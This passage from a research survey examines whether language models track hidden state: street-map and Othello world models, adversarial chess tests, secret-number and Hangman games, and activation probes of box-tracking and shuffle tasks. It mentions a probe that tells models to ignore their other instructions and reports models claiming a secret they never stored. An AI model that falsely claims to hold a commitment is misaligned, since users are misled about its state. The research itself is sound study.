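A detour test measured whether any of this mattered for driving. At each step, the model's turn was replaced, with some probability, by another legal one. Without detours, 99 percent of the shortest-route model's rides were valid. This fell to 69 percent when 1 percent of turns were random detours, and to 8 percent when 10 percent were. The random-walk model's rides were valid 97 percent of the time when half the turns were random detours, and 74 percent when three quarters were. With three quarters of turns still replaced, but always by the legal turn the model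 ranked lowest, 51 percent were valid. The model trained on routes with traffic was the most fragile, with 52 percent of its rides valid when 1 percent of turns were random detours. The three models therefore rank in the same order as on compression.

The same metrics separated two existing models of the board game Othello that looked similar on the older tests. The model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When one move in ten was replaced with a random legal move, 5 percent of the championship model's games remained valid, compared with 97 percent of the synthetic model's. Human experts play a narrow range of moves, which may be why a model learns less from their games about what is legal.

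The researchers had no token probabilities for large language models, so they used a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. The state is the set of arrangements still possible. They gave a model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, then asked after each set whether a further statement was allowed. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression. Across eight models, all long since superseded, scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.53.

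These puzzle scores are hard to interpret because a single disagreement in five trials counts as a failure. A model that tracked the state perfectly but misjudged one statement in twenty at random would score only about 0.61. Random misjudgements on about one statement in six would produce GPT-4's 0.21. Repeating each question and comparing the answer rates for the two histories would distinguish random inconsistency from a real difference between them.

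### Later tests

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) objects that the probability threshold in the 2024 metrics is arbitrary. It avoids the threshold by looking for a single legal sequence after which the model's top choice is illegal. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on chess games and tested them against adversaries. The strongest adversary chose the move after which the model gave the most probability to an illegal reply. All 24 models made errors, even those whose next moves were legal more than 99.7 percent of the time on ordinary games. An adversary that always played the move the model gave the lowest probability, as in the detour test, worked about as well as one that played at random.

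The model that looked safest was trained on 16 million human games, and the strongest adversary succeeded against it in under 40 percent of attempts. When games began with 60 random legal moves, the success rate rose to 86 percent, so the model's good record depended on staying close to its training games. This kind of test can prove that a model is unsound, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that it is sound, because the search may have missed the right continuation.

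Models that do not group histories by the true state may group them by something coarser. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on many small invented tasks whose answers depended only on the true state, then checked whether the models extended the answers to other histories in the same state. Othello models often treated different boards alike when they had the same legal next moves, which is how a system would group them if continuations were only one move long. A model fine-tuned to predict the board often predicted a wrong board that had the right set of legal moves.

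Next-token training gives a transformer little reason to summarise the past in a single vector, because attention lets it look up earlier tokens. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that correct next-token predictions therefore do not guarantee that the model's final vector at each position contains such a summary. They also train the model to predict its own next vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if the model meets both objectives perfectly, each vector holds everything in the history that is relevant to the future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports a related result for the taxi rides. Models trained to predict more tokens ahead had more similar activations after different routes to the same place with the same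 goal.

### The same failures with a good map inside

Vafa and colleagues concluded in 2024 that their taxi models were very far from recovering the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the random-walk model and found a good map. From activations in a middle layer, they could decode 99.6 percent of intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy. They could also recover where a move leads for 89.2 percent of the legal moves they tested. The model's moves also depended on these activations. For 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test, there was at least one scene in which editing the activations to place the taxi next to its goal made the model's next move go to the goal.

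They then returned to the compression test and inspected 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection with the same goal. The model failed the test on 94 pairs, but in all 146 the activations after both routes encoded the correct intersection. The errors arose later, in the continuations, which took the taxi on long rides far from its goal, a situation that training almost never included. On these rides the signal for the current position weakened, interference from other intersections strengthened, and the model sometimes made a move that was illegal there but legal at another intersection. When they moved the goal farther away without changing the two routes, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the model still encoded the right intersection at the end of both routes in 99.8 percent of cases.

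By the Myhill-Nerode definition, the two routes led to different behavioural states, since some continuation was acceptable after one and not after the other. It was a mistake to infer from this that the model had placed them at different points on a map, or that it had no coherent map. The detailed analysis concerns the random-walk model, which already had near-perfect distinction scores, so it is weaker evidence that the models trained on shortest routes have coherent maps.

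A good score doesn't reveal the mechanism either. The synthetic Othello model's score of 0.98 means that it almost always accepted the same continuations after openings that led to the same board. It could get that score by updating the board after each move or by rebuilding it from the list of moves each time. Beckmann and colleagues could tell which method the taxi model used because they had its activations. The model lost track of its location when they erased its record of recent positions, but not when they erased the past moves. It was therefore updating a running estimate of its position, though a model that replayed every turn from the origin could have produced the same rides.

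## When a model says it has picked a secret, has it stored one?

The boxes, taxi rides and board games all leave a record in the text, so a model that has lost track can in principle work out the state again. But when a model says it has thought of a number between 1 and 10, the text contains only the claim, not the number. Researchers have built guessing games around this, and models have mostly done badly at them. A bad result can have several causes, though, and a model can get some good results without storing a secret.

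### Adding up the yeses

Imagine a player who privately picks a number $S$ from 1 to $n$ and honestly answers one question of the form "Is it $i$?". The chance of a yes is the chance that the player picked $i$, so

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes to } i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(S = i) = 1$$

The player's preferences don't matter. Someone who picks 7 half the time says yes to 7 half the time and to one of the other numbers the rest of the time.

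Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied this test to 17 models in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, another version of their study on latent state persistence. They scripted the opening, including the model's reply that it had thought of an integer between 1 and 10. They then asked about each number in 200 separate continuations and added up the ten rates of yes answers. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, never said yes, and two others each said it once in 2,000 answers. The sum was 0.640 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B, the highest of any model. The models that said yes favoured 7, as people do.

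A guess at one number in ten is usually wrong, so "no" is the safe reply to any single guess. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models were estimating this probability. But a player who has one of the ten numbers in mind can't truthfully say no to all of them.

Sums near 1 are harder to interpret. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085, which is within sampling error of 1, so Huang and colleagues tested it on other ranges.

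| Range | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–5 | 1–7 | 1–9 | 1–10 | 1–20 | 1–30 | 1–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of "yes" rates | 0 | 2.180 | 1.600 | 0.920 | 2.025 | 1.085 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.005 |

With three numbers to choose from, the model said yes about 73 percent of the time on average, so its yes rates for the three numbers added up to about 2.2, as if it had two secrets. With twenty numbers, it hardly ever said yes. How often it said yes varied with the range, and for 1 to 10 the rates happened to add up to about 1.

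Honest play therefore requires the yes rates to sum to 1, but a program that stores nothing can also meet this condition by saying yes to each guess with probability one tenth. If a tester asks that program about all ten numbers in separate branches, it gives exactly one yes only 39 percent of the time. The individual rates are more informative than their sum, because a stored number would make one rate 1 and the others 0.

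Five of the 17 models were reasoning models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning did not help. But their script supplied the reply in which the model claims to have picked a number, so the reasoning models never had a first turn in which to write one down.

### Consistent with what?

The same study tests for contradictions within a single conversation. The model is asked to imagine an object, then answers up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. A model fails if it contradicts itself, for example by calling its object heavier than an elephant and later lighter than a cat. GPT-4o mini failed in all 200 games, most often after 20 to 30 questions, and GPT-4o failed in 173. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were checking each reply against the earlier ones instead of referring to a stored object.

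Their own control weakens this reading. GPT-4o still failed in 158 games when they named the object in every question, and in 145 when they also supplied the correct rankings of the reference objects. An error rate of one question in 200 would spoil about 71 percent of games this long, so most of these failures could be ordinary comparison errors, made even though each question named the object.

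Another task is a mathematical card trick. The model thinks of four numbers, then silently rearranges and discards them in a series of moves. If the numbers are 4, 7, 2 and 9, repeating them gives 4 7 2 9 4 7 2 9, and moving the first to the end gives 7 2 9 4 7 2 9 4. The model then takes the first three and inserts them somewhere in the middle, which leaves a 4 at each end. It sets the front 4 aside, and the remaining moves discard numbers until only the back 4 is left. The two remaining numbers must match, whichever four the model started with. Llama 3.1 405B did best among the models that answered directly, with a match in 26 percent of 150 trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, got a match every time.

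Neither result is much evidence about storage. A reasoning model can wait until the final question, then invent four numbers and write out every move. A model that answers "7 and 7" also passes, without performing any of the moves. About two thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini involved a 7.

*Evaluating Reasoning in Large Language Models with a Modified Think-a-Number Game* (Hoza, 2025) shows how well models can do when they only need to agree with the text. Four GPT models had to keep a hidden number and an arithmetic transformation of it through as many as 9 or 11 yes/no questions, then reveal both. Hoza counted a game as correct if the revealed values fitted the earlier answers, and found no sharp drop in accuracy over tens of thousands of trials. But a model could pass by choosing a number that fits at the end. To find out whether the number existed earlier, a tester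 has to compare conversations that diverge.

### Replaying the same moment

In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues proposed making such a comparison by regenerating the model's final answer in a game of twenty questions. A model that had settled on an object at the start should name the same one each time. They describe the objects that still fit the answers as existing "in superposition", though they don't claim that the model explicitly represents this set. They reported no counts, so their argument rests on how sampling works. They also noted that recording the object in encoded form in the visible dialogue would easily fix the problem.

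Greedy decoding makes the replay stricter because every run is identical up to the point where the branches split. A tester can ask in one branch whether the number is above 50, and in another whether it is 50 or below. If both answers follow from one stored number, one will be yes and the other no. Two yeses rule this out, although they could come from a habit of agreeing. The test is only approximate on commercial services, because rounding differences on the server can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

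Shkolnikov gives the general argument. When a model told to choose secretly has replied only "DONE", the prompt and that word completely determine its state. If a tester keeps the temperature at zero until the last question, then samples an answer of 3 in one run and 7 in another, the difference arose during sampling, because nothing differed before. Shkolnikov uses "deferred commitment" for the error of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the choice existed earlier. The deferred-choice account is the corresponding claim about the model. A deterministic answer isn't evidence of an earlier choice either, because the model computes it only after reading the question.

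This argument shows only that a model can't hold 3 in one run and 7 in another after identical text. The model could still form the same number in every run and report it unreliably, so experiments are needed to find out whether it forms a number at all.

### Did the target move, or was there none?

Luo and colleagues believe models do pick a target and then drift from it. They separate external inconsistency, in which a model's answers contradict each other, from implicit inconsistency, in which the target changes but every answer fits both the old and new targets. For example, a model might start with an Arctic bear and end with a panda without giving an answer that is false for either.

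In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the model chooses from a list of ten numbers or ten entities, and a second model asks the questions. After each turn, the researchers ask for the index of the chosen item in a side branch, then discard the branch so that the probe can't affect the game. They set the temperature to zero wherever the service allowed it. Because each index is a single token, log-probabilities give a full distribution over the ten candidates for several of the models.

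GPT-4o changed the target it named on 43 percent of turns in the number game and 23 percent in the entity game. It did so at least once in every dialogue, although a judge model found no contradictions in its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a new number at every turn but changed entities on only 12 percent of turns. Luo and colleagues conclude that coherent answers don't guarantee a stable goal, and that models need something to keep a goal stable. This matters for dialogue agents meant to play a consistent character.

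They also tried to train the drift away in Qwen-2.5-14B. A penalty for departing from the first probe's distribution cut the drift rate from 37 to 14 percent, but the judge still found contradictions in every dialogue. Evidently, a model can learn to repeat its answers to probes without playing consistently with them. Training on the probe answers alone cut contradictions to 14 percent of dialogues but left the drift rate at 32 percent.

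Shkolnikov doubts that there was a target to drift from, and tested whether there was one in Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly. A script wrote the reply "DONE" and all the later yes/no answers, so every run had the same transcript. When asked which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers across the ten, and the answers drifted over repeated probes much as Luo and colleagues had found. Shkolnikov then added a sentence to the system message saying that the secret choice was index 8. The models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the answer probability, and the drift rate fell to essentially zero. Asked for the number behind the index, each model gave the right one in all 160 cases. In another condition, Shkolnikov let the model sample a choice and put it into the transcript, and later answers matched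 it in about 99 percent of branches.

Shkolnikov also reproduced the probe that Luo and colleagues used, which tells the model to ignore its other instructions and give the index. Shkolnikov first used a stronger instruction from the wrong listing in their paper, then corrected the mistake and collected the data again. In the corrected results, the override wording changed the answers mainly when no secret was present, as expected if the models were composing an answer on the spot.

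The control shows that the probe can detect a secret and that these models can use one that is written down. But the secret was in the system message the whole time, so the control doesn't show whether a model could keep an unwritten one.

The drift rate also counts every change in the number a model would name, even a change needed to stay consistent with its answers. Suppose a model would name 35 if probed, and then answers yes to "Is it above 50?". A model that had stored 35 would have said no, but a model with nothing stored can say yes and must then name a number above 50 to stay consistent. The definition of implicit inconsistency excludes this case because 35 no longer fits the answers, but the drift rate includes it. Some of the measured drift may therefore come from models staying consistent with their own answers. Luo and colleagues' practical warning still holds, since a model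 with no target is no steadier than one whose target moves.

### Hangman, and what the impossibility proof shows

Baldelli and colleagues ask whether an ordinary chat model could do any better. They define a public-only chat agent as one whose reply depends only on the visible history $H_{t-1}$ and the latest message $x_t$:

$$y_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In their tasks, the agent picks a secret $s$ from a set $D$ at the start and must then reply according to a fixed rule $R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t)$. In Hangman, the rule gives the positions of the guessed letter. They want the agent to meet two conditions. Hidden-state consistency requires every reply to follow the rule for one fixed secret in $D$. Public underdetermination requires the history to leave at least one other candidate possible until the rules of the game determine the secret. By their theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee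 both.

The proof uses two secrets that fit the same text, such as "planet" and "magnet" after six blanks. When the player guesses P, the agent must show the letter if the secret is "planet" and must not if it is "magnet". No single distribution of replies can do both, even if the agent randomises.

The proof does not cover an agent that always uses the same secret, such as a program that plays "planet" in every game. The program's replies are all correct for that secret, and after six blanks the history still fits thousands of words. The program therefore meets both conditions as written, which contradicts the theorem.

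The gap is in the step "if the secret is 'magnet'". For this program it never is. The definition asks for consistency with *some* secret, whereas the proof asks for consistency with *every* secret that the text leaves open. A less dull program could compute its word from the opening exchange:

$$s = f(x_1, y_1), \qquad y_t = R(s, H_{t-1}, x_t) \quad \text{for } t > 1$$

Here $f$ might use the wording of the first reply to pick a word of the right length. Because a language model samples that wording, the secret would differ from game to game, and a player who didn't know $f$ couldn't predict it. The proof does establish that the secret can't vary between runs with the same transcript, and Shkolnikov's argument implies the same limit.

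Real models do have favourites. When Baldelli and colleagues had models reveal their Hangman words, GPT-OSS 120B (an open-weight OpenAI model) mostly said "planet", GPT-OSS 20B leaned towards "python" and Qwen3-32B towards "elephant". In a second game, where the model plays a patient with a hidden condition, GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured sarcoidosis. A model that also played as if its favourite were the secret could pass the test, so we need to know whether any do.

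To find out, they had a scripted player open the game and ask three questions, four turns in all, then forked the conversation. One branch asked the model to reveal its secret. Five others each asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, the revealed word being one of the five and the rest fitting everything said so far. A model passed if it confirmed the revealed secret and rejected the others. Baldelli and colleagues sorted the failures into four types:

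- leakage, where the model gave the secret away during play
- over-confirmation, where it confirmed the revealed secret and at least one other
- state substitution, where it denied the revealed secret and confirmed another
- all denial, where it rejected every candidate

A model that answered yes at random would pass at most 8 percent of the time, and it would reach that maximum if its probability of saying yes were one in five. The table gives the range of pass rates across four models (GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, Qwen3 32B and 235B), with 50 games in each setting.

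| What the agent keeps between turns | Hangman | Hidden condition |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| Visible conversation plus one of four retrieval-based memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All its earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private notebook that it may choose to rewrite | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private notebook that the software has it rewrite every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

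The retrieval systems failed because they save what appears in the conversation, and the secret doesn't appear there. One of them recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H, whereas a notebook that worked contained the word "puzzle". The notebook also used under 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the agents that kept all their reasoning.

In the hidden-condition game, GPT-OSS 120B scored 50 percent, far above the random rate, with a memory system that contained no secret. A likely reason is the model's tendency to pick sarcoidosis, which it could do independently in each branch. Qwen3 32B scored below 21 percent even with a notebook. It tended to reveal the condition during play, which counts as a failure no matter how well the model has stored it.

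The plain chat models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS 20B usually denied every candidate, while GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several Hangman words. Forking after two, six or eight turns instead of four made little difference for GPT-OSS 120B. It scored 8 to 18 percent without a notebook and 96 to 98 percent with one.

### Choosing, storing and reading back

To play honestly, a model has to choose an option, keep it available, and use it to answer questions. Failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answers, but some of the experiments distinguish between these failures.

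| Step | What failure means | Test that isolates it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Nothing definite exists when the model says it is ready | Ask "Which one?" in many branches straight after the claim | Shkolnikov found answers spread over all ten options |
| Storing | A choice existed and is no longer available | Let the model write its choice in its reasoning, then keep or delete the reasoning | Baldelli and colleagues got 82–98% in Hangman with it, 2–12% without |
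| Reading back | The choice is available but the answers don't follow it | State the secret in the context | Shkolnikov's models reported it almost perfectly; GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 158 of 200 long games |

Gemini 3 clearly failed to keep its chosen word when Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with three commercial chat products on 25 November 2025. Its reasoning summary showed it choosing "GALAXY" and displaying six blanks, but when asked about the letter A, it reasoned that the word was "JUNGLE" and answered that there was no A. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered the question about A as if they had a word. All three later conceded that they had none, but this is weak evidence, because the prompt asked them to admit it if they could not see the word in the conversation. These were single games, and none of the studies covers the flagship models of late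 2026. A reasoning model that writes down its secret should pass wherever the service keeps the reasoning between turns, as the agents that kept all their reasoning did.

A transformer's only source of randomness is token sampling, so a model asked to pick a secret at random without writing anything can draw only on the words already in the transcript. Waiting until it samples an answer is a sensible way to get a random choice, but then its earlier statement that it had picked a secret was false.

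The test for whether the model chose a number also depends on the model being able to read that number back. If answers to "Which one?" are spread out, the model may have formed a number that it can't report. Later positions can read a value only in layers above the one where it formed, so a number that forms in a late layer leaves few layers in which to compare it with a guess. Stating the secret in the context doesn't test for this, because written text enters at the first layer.

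Suppose instead that a model said 7 in every branch and answered every other question consistently with 7. It might have stored the 7 when it said it was ready, or it might work out 7 again each time it is asked, because the opening text and the weights are the same. Either way, it would pass the sum-to-one test and the fork test, and only examining its activations could show which had happened.

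## Does a model update the state as it reads or work it out when asked?

In the boxes task, the text determines what every box contains after each operation, so researchers know what to look for in a model's activations, unlike when a model claims to have picked a number. Tang and colleagues looked for the boxes' contents inside open models and concluded that the models work them out only when a question names a box. Other experiments have found that some models do compute results as they read, mostly on tasks where the next token regularly depends on those results.

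### Looking for the boxes in the activations

Kim and Schuster's original texts say "Box 1 contains the apple". The question opens with the same wording, so a model can sometimes answer correctly by copying what followed those words earlier. Tang and colleagues changed the wording to "The apple is in Box 1" and used up to three objects per box and up to twelve operations. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B, which had extra training on code, and Llama-3.1-70B.

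They compared two pairs of hypotheses. H1 and H2 are about what the model computes across the text, and H3 and H4 are about what it does at the last word of the question.

| Hypothesis | What the model does | What probes at the last word should find | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Updates every box as it reads | The contents of all seven boxes | Not found |
| H2 | Gathers facts about one box once the question names it | The contents of that box only | Supported |
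| H3 | Applies the relevant operations one after another, layer by layer | Earlier contents in lower layers, final contents higher up | Not found |
| H4 | Combines the relevant operations in parallel | Earlier and final contents at about the same layers | Supported |

In CodeLlama, probes that predicted which of all the boxes held each mentioned object scored under 0.3, with chance at about 0.12. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the queried box scored close to 0.9, with chance at 0.5. A third set accurately predicted whether the text had mentioned an object. The last position therefore had information about which objects were mentioned and which were in the queried box, but little about which of the other boxes held the rest.

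Tang and colleagues also tested the looser version of the carried-forward account, in which the model would update Box 1 at the "1" in "Put the watch into Box 1" and leave the result there. They trained probes at the box number in each operation. For CodeLlama, these probes were 88 percent accurate, compared with 89 percent at the end of the question, but the many objects outside the box inflate both figures. Only 13 percent of the objects that the probes placed in the box were there, compared with 57 percent at the end of the question. The probes found only 29 percent of the objects that were in the box, compared with 63 percent at the end of the question.

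The strongest reason for caution is that both models usually got the task wrong. The probes used prompts without worked examples, and with these CodeLlama gave the exact contents in 5 percent of texts where one operation affected the queried box, while Llama did so in 29 percent. Many of CodeLlama's errors were failures to say that a box was empty. Two worked examples raised Llama's score to 91 percent, and it might process the text differently when it succeeds that often. For H3 and H4, Tang and colleagues used only texts that the model had answered correctly. The probes were also linear, so they could have missed a table stored in a more complicated form.

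### How the model finds the objects

The model still does some of the computation while it reads. Tang and colleagues traced the answer to "Put" questions through four groups of attention heads, the units that move information between positions. One group links the object to the box within each sentence. When the question mentions Box 1, a second group attends to the earlier "1" and retrieves where the object comes in the order of the text. A third passes this position to the last word, and a fourth uses it to find and copy the object.

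Zhou found a similar pointer for facts that never change. In models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, the queried fact's position among the facts in the text explained 66, 29 and 49 percent, respectively, of the variation that the question caused in the activations. The person the question was about explained none of it. When the names and the facts came in different orders, the activations followed the order of the facts in at least 96 percent of cases.

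Removal works differently, because the model has to avoid naming an object that is still in the text. Tang and colleagues compared texts with and without a sentence such as "Remove the apple from Box 1" and checked how highly the model ranked "apple" as the next word. Adding the sentence lowered the removed object's rank relative to the other objects, even when the question was about a different box, though the drop was then smaller. The comparison uses only the model's output scores, and it gave the same result in most of the other Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models they tried.

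Probes trained to classify each object and box as absent, present or removed detected a "removed" signal at both the object's name and the box number in the removal sentence. Erasing the signal at the name made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. The model therefore did not use the information at the box number about which box had lost the object. It seems to mark the object as gone from every box.

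### Three tests that need only outputs

In the original dataset, an object is never in two boxes at once, so deleting it everywhere gives the same answer as deleting it from one box. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote 300 texts for each of three situations in which the two kinds of deletion give different answers. The failure rate is the share of texts for which the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

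| Situation | Example | Correct answer | CodeLlama-13B failures | Llama-3.1-70B failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal from a box the object is not in | The hat is in Box 3; remove the hat from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | hat | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Same object in two boxes | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and Box 3 also holds a jar; remove the pill from Box 0; what is in Box 3? | jar, pill | 0.56 | 0.27 |
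| Removed object put back | The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1; remove the peach, then put it in Box 0; what is in Box 0? | apple, peach | 0.62 | 0.01 |

The test with two pills is the cleanest because removing one of two pills is an ordinary request. In the hat example, the instruction is impossible to follow, and a reader could reasonably take it to mean that the hat should go.

The rates also need a baseline, because a model may omit an object for reasons unrelated to removal. In a simpler test with a single "Put" operation, CodeLlama gave the full contents only 19 percent of the time, usually naming either the original objects or the new one. Someone with access only to outputs could rerun each text without the removal sentence and compare the answers. Tang and colleagues instead erased the model's internal "removed" signal on the texts where it had failed. For CodeLlama, this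 restored the object to the answer in 66 percent of the failures in the first situation and 73 percent in the second, but in only 24 percent when the text had put the object back. Most failures in that last case probably have another cause, such as losing the order of the operations.

Llama almost never failed when an object came back, so it must take some account of order, which doesn't fit a permanent deletion. Its pattern of failures would also fit a model that carries forward one location per object. Such a table would lose the hat in the first situation and could not hold two pills in the second, but it would handle the returning peach. The outputs cannot rule out this kind of table, but the whole-world probes are evidence against it, because they tested for exactly that and mostly failed to find it. Even passing all three tests would not show that a model updates the state as it reads,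 since it could go back to the text for each question and combine the operations correctly.

CodeLlama and Llama 3.1 date from 2023 and 2024, and nobody seems to have published results of the three tests on the flagship models of late 2026. High scores on other tracking tests are poor evidence that newer models would pass these three. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports that very small models can beat people at following objects through stories, even when told not to write any reasoning. But its questions ask where an object ended up. In its simplest story, Dora puts a book in a basket and the model has to say where the book is. A model could do well on such questions without keeping track of what each container holds.

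Models that reason in writing can get around the problem by listing the contents after each operation. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026) tested this on stories with 20 actions, after fine-tuning a small Qwen model to answer questions about what the characters believed. It reports 87 percent accuracy when the model wrote out the full state at each step and 44 percent when it wrote only what had changed, at a roughly similar length.

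### Shuffles, where no sentence names the answer

Li and colleagues reached a different result with a different task. Their models read a series of shuffles of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects. The researchers considered four ways a transformer might do this.

| Algorithm | Method | Longest series with *L* layers | Errors on longer series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Applies one shuffle per layer | About *L* | Failure tied to depth |
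| Parallel | Combines all the shuffles in a fixed number of layers | No limit from depth, but known only for three objects | None tied to depth |
| Associative | Merges neighbouring stretches, doubling their length at each layer | About $2^L$ | Order and parity fail together |
| Parity-associative | Works out the parity first, then merges stretches to find the rest | About $2^L$ | Order fails first, parity later |

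Parity is whether a shuffle takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Changing ABC to BAC takes one swap, so it is odd, and changing ABC to BCA takes two, so it is even. A model can easily find the parity of a long series of shuffles because it only has to check whether the number of odd shuffles is odd.

In the associative algorithm, the vector at position *t* after layer *l* covers the last $2^l$ shuffles:

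$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1}$$

After eight shuffles, numbered 0 to 7, the last position first combines shuffles 6 and 7. At the next layer it brings in the combined result for 4 and 5 from position 5, and then the result for 0 to 3 from position 3. The model prepares partial results at earlier positions, but it doesn't update a single running order as it would under the carried-forward account, because each position rebuilds the product of all the shuffles so far from results for shorter stretches.

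Li and colleagues trained models on sequences of 100 shuffles, mostly starting from Pythia-160M, a small 12-layer model. The models learned either the associative or the parity-associative algorithm, and the researchers found no evidence of the other two. The outputs alone are enough to exclude the sequential algorithm, since a 12-layer model that applies one shuffle per layer could not get sequences of nearly 100 right.

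Sequence length is less useful for identifying the other algorithms. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the length they had trained on, then failed abruptly. With twelve layers, the associative algorithm could in principle handle 4,096 shuffles, so the cutoff reflected the training lengths more than the number of layers.

The type of mistake helps show which algorithm a model uses. Three objects have five wrong orders, two of which have the right parity, so a model that errs at random should get the parity right in 40 percent of its mistakes. In models that used the parity-associative algorithm, parity stayed correct on longer series than the order did, so many of their mistakes should have the right parity. In models that used the associative algorithm, parity and order failed at the same length. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a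 model learned, so a result for one model need not hold for another with the same design.

Tang and colleagues suspect that the two studies' results differ because their own texts name every object that an operation affects, so a model can find the statements about Box 1 and copy the objects from them. In a shuffle, no sentence says where an object ended up, so the model has to combine the steps. Another likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained their models to give the order after every shuffle, whereas Tang and colleagues took existing models and asked one question at the end. Training on every intermediate order makes the running result useful at each step. The same was true for the taxi model that kept an estimate of its position, because each legal turn depended on where it was.

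The harder boxes test, which includes instructions like "move the contents of Box 0 to Box 1", falls between the two because collecting every sentence about Box 1 is not enough to work out what it contains. Li and colleagues leave open whether the algorithms they found also operate when models read ordinary language.

### Does training reward preparation?

Wu and colleagues measured how much a model pre-caches, meaning how much it prepares results for later positions. They used myopic training, which blocks the training signal from later errors back to earlier positions. A model trained this way can still produce breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones, but its training does not reward pre-caching.

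On a sum-of-sines task, normally trained models had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic ones had errors between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26. Probes confirmed that the normal model computed each sine when the number arrived, so a model can pre-cache when a task requires it.

The result was weaker on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a prediction error of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. The myopic model therefore got 94 percent of the normal model's benefit from using earlier text. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size in a series of models up to 2.8 billion parameters, so in 2024 it looked as if small models mostly reused information they had computed for the current token, while larger ones increasingly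 computed information in advance for later tokens.

The gap between myopic and normal training does not depend only on model size. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny models on children's stories and found a much larger gap, with an error of 3.29 under myopic training and 2.53 under normal training. The models could learn grammar without pre-caching, but they needed it for less local information, such as how far into the story a word was.

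The same study identifies a third way for a feature to arise. Every position uses the same weights, so a computation that training develops because it helps at one position also runs at others where it has no immediate use. In a model that played Othello, this sharing and pre-caching both helped the model learn the squares that did not affect the next legal move. Only the squares that affected the next legal move also benefited from the direct pressure to predict the next token, and the model represented them more accurately. This would explain why the models tested by Vafa, Chang and colleagues confused boards with the same legal moves.

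Rofin and colleagues also switched off individual features in a pretrained model, Gemma 2 2B, and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. The features with the most extreme ratios between the two effects, in either direction, tended to concern code and other formal text. Code often refers back to variables whose values have changed, which may partly explain why training on code improves performance on the boxes task.

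A model can prepare information for later positions without planning the later words. In Gemma, the features that contributed most to predicting tokens several steps ahead were less pre-cached than others, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation for this kind of foresight. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) defines planning more strictly, requiring that a feature both represent a later token and influence whether the model produces it.

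How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compressed activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes before an answer carried about the codes for its later tokens. In path-finding, where an early turn can make the goal unreachable, the activations contained information about tokens well beyond the next one. In a local syntax task, the information was mostly about the next token. The models also retained information about correct paths that they did not write. The measure only supports comparisons within a task, so it doesn't show how much planning a model does overall.

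### Asking before the events

Putting the question first should help a model that works out the state when asked, but it could also help one that keeps a summary of limited size as it reads. A full record of ten objects in the boxes task takes 30 bits. If the model knows from the start that the question will be about Box 1, it needs only 10 bits, one per object for whether that object is in Box 1, as long as every operation names its objects.

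Zou and Tang (2026), in *Trace as State*, show how much more memory a system can need, in the worst case, when it reads its starting state after the instructions instead of before them. Suppose a system can be in four states, and each instruction specifies where every state leads. If the system is given its starting state first, it only has to store its current state, which takes two bits. If it is given the starting state last, it has to store where each of the four possible starts would have led, which takes eight bits because there are $4^4 = 256$ possibilities. With $b$ bits of state, the requirement grows from $b$ to $b\,2^b$ bits. The bound applies to a system that reads once and cannot go back, whereas a transformer keeps access to every earlier token, so Zou and Tang use the bound as motivation, not as a model of real tasks.

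They then tried it on GraphWalks, a benchmark with long lists of connections between nodes, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Both versions put the question after the list, and one also put it before the list.

| Task | Question at end only | Question at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| Find every node that points to a given node | 29.2% | 53.0% |
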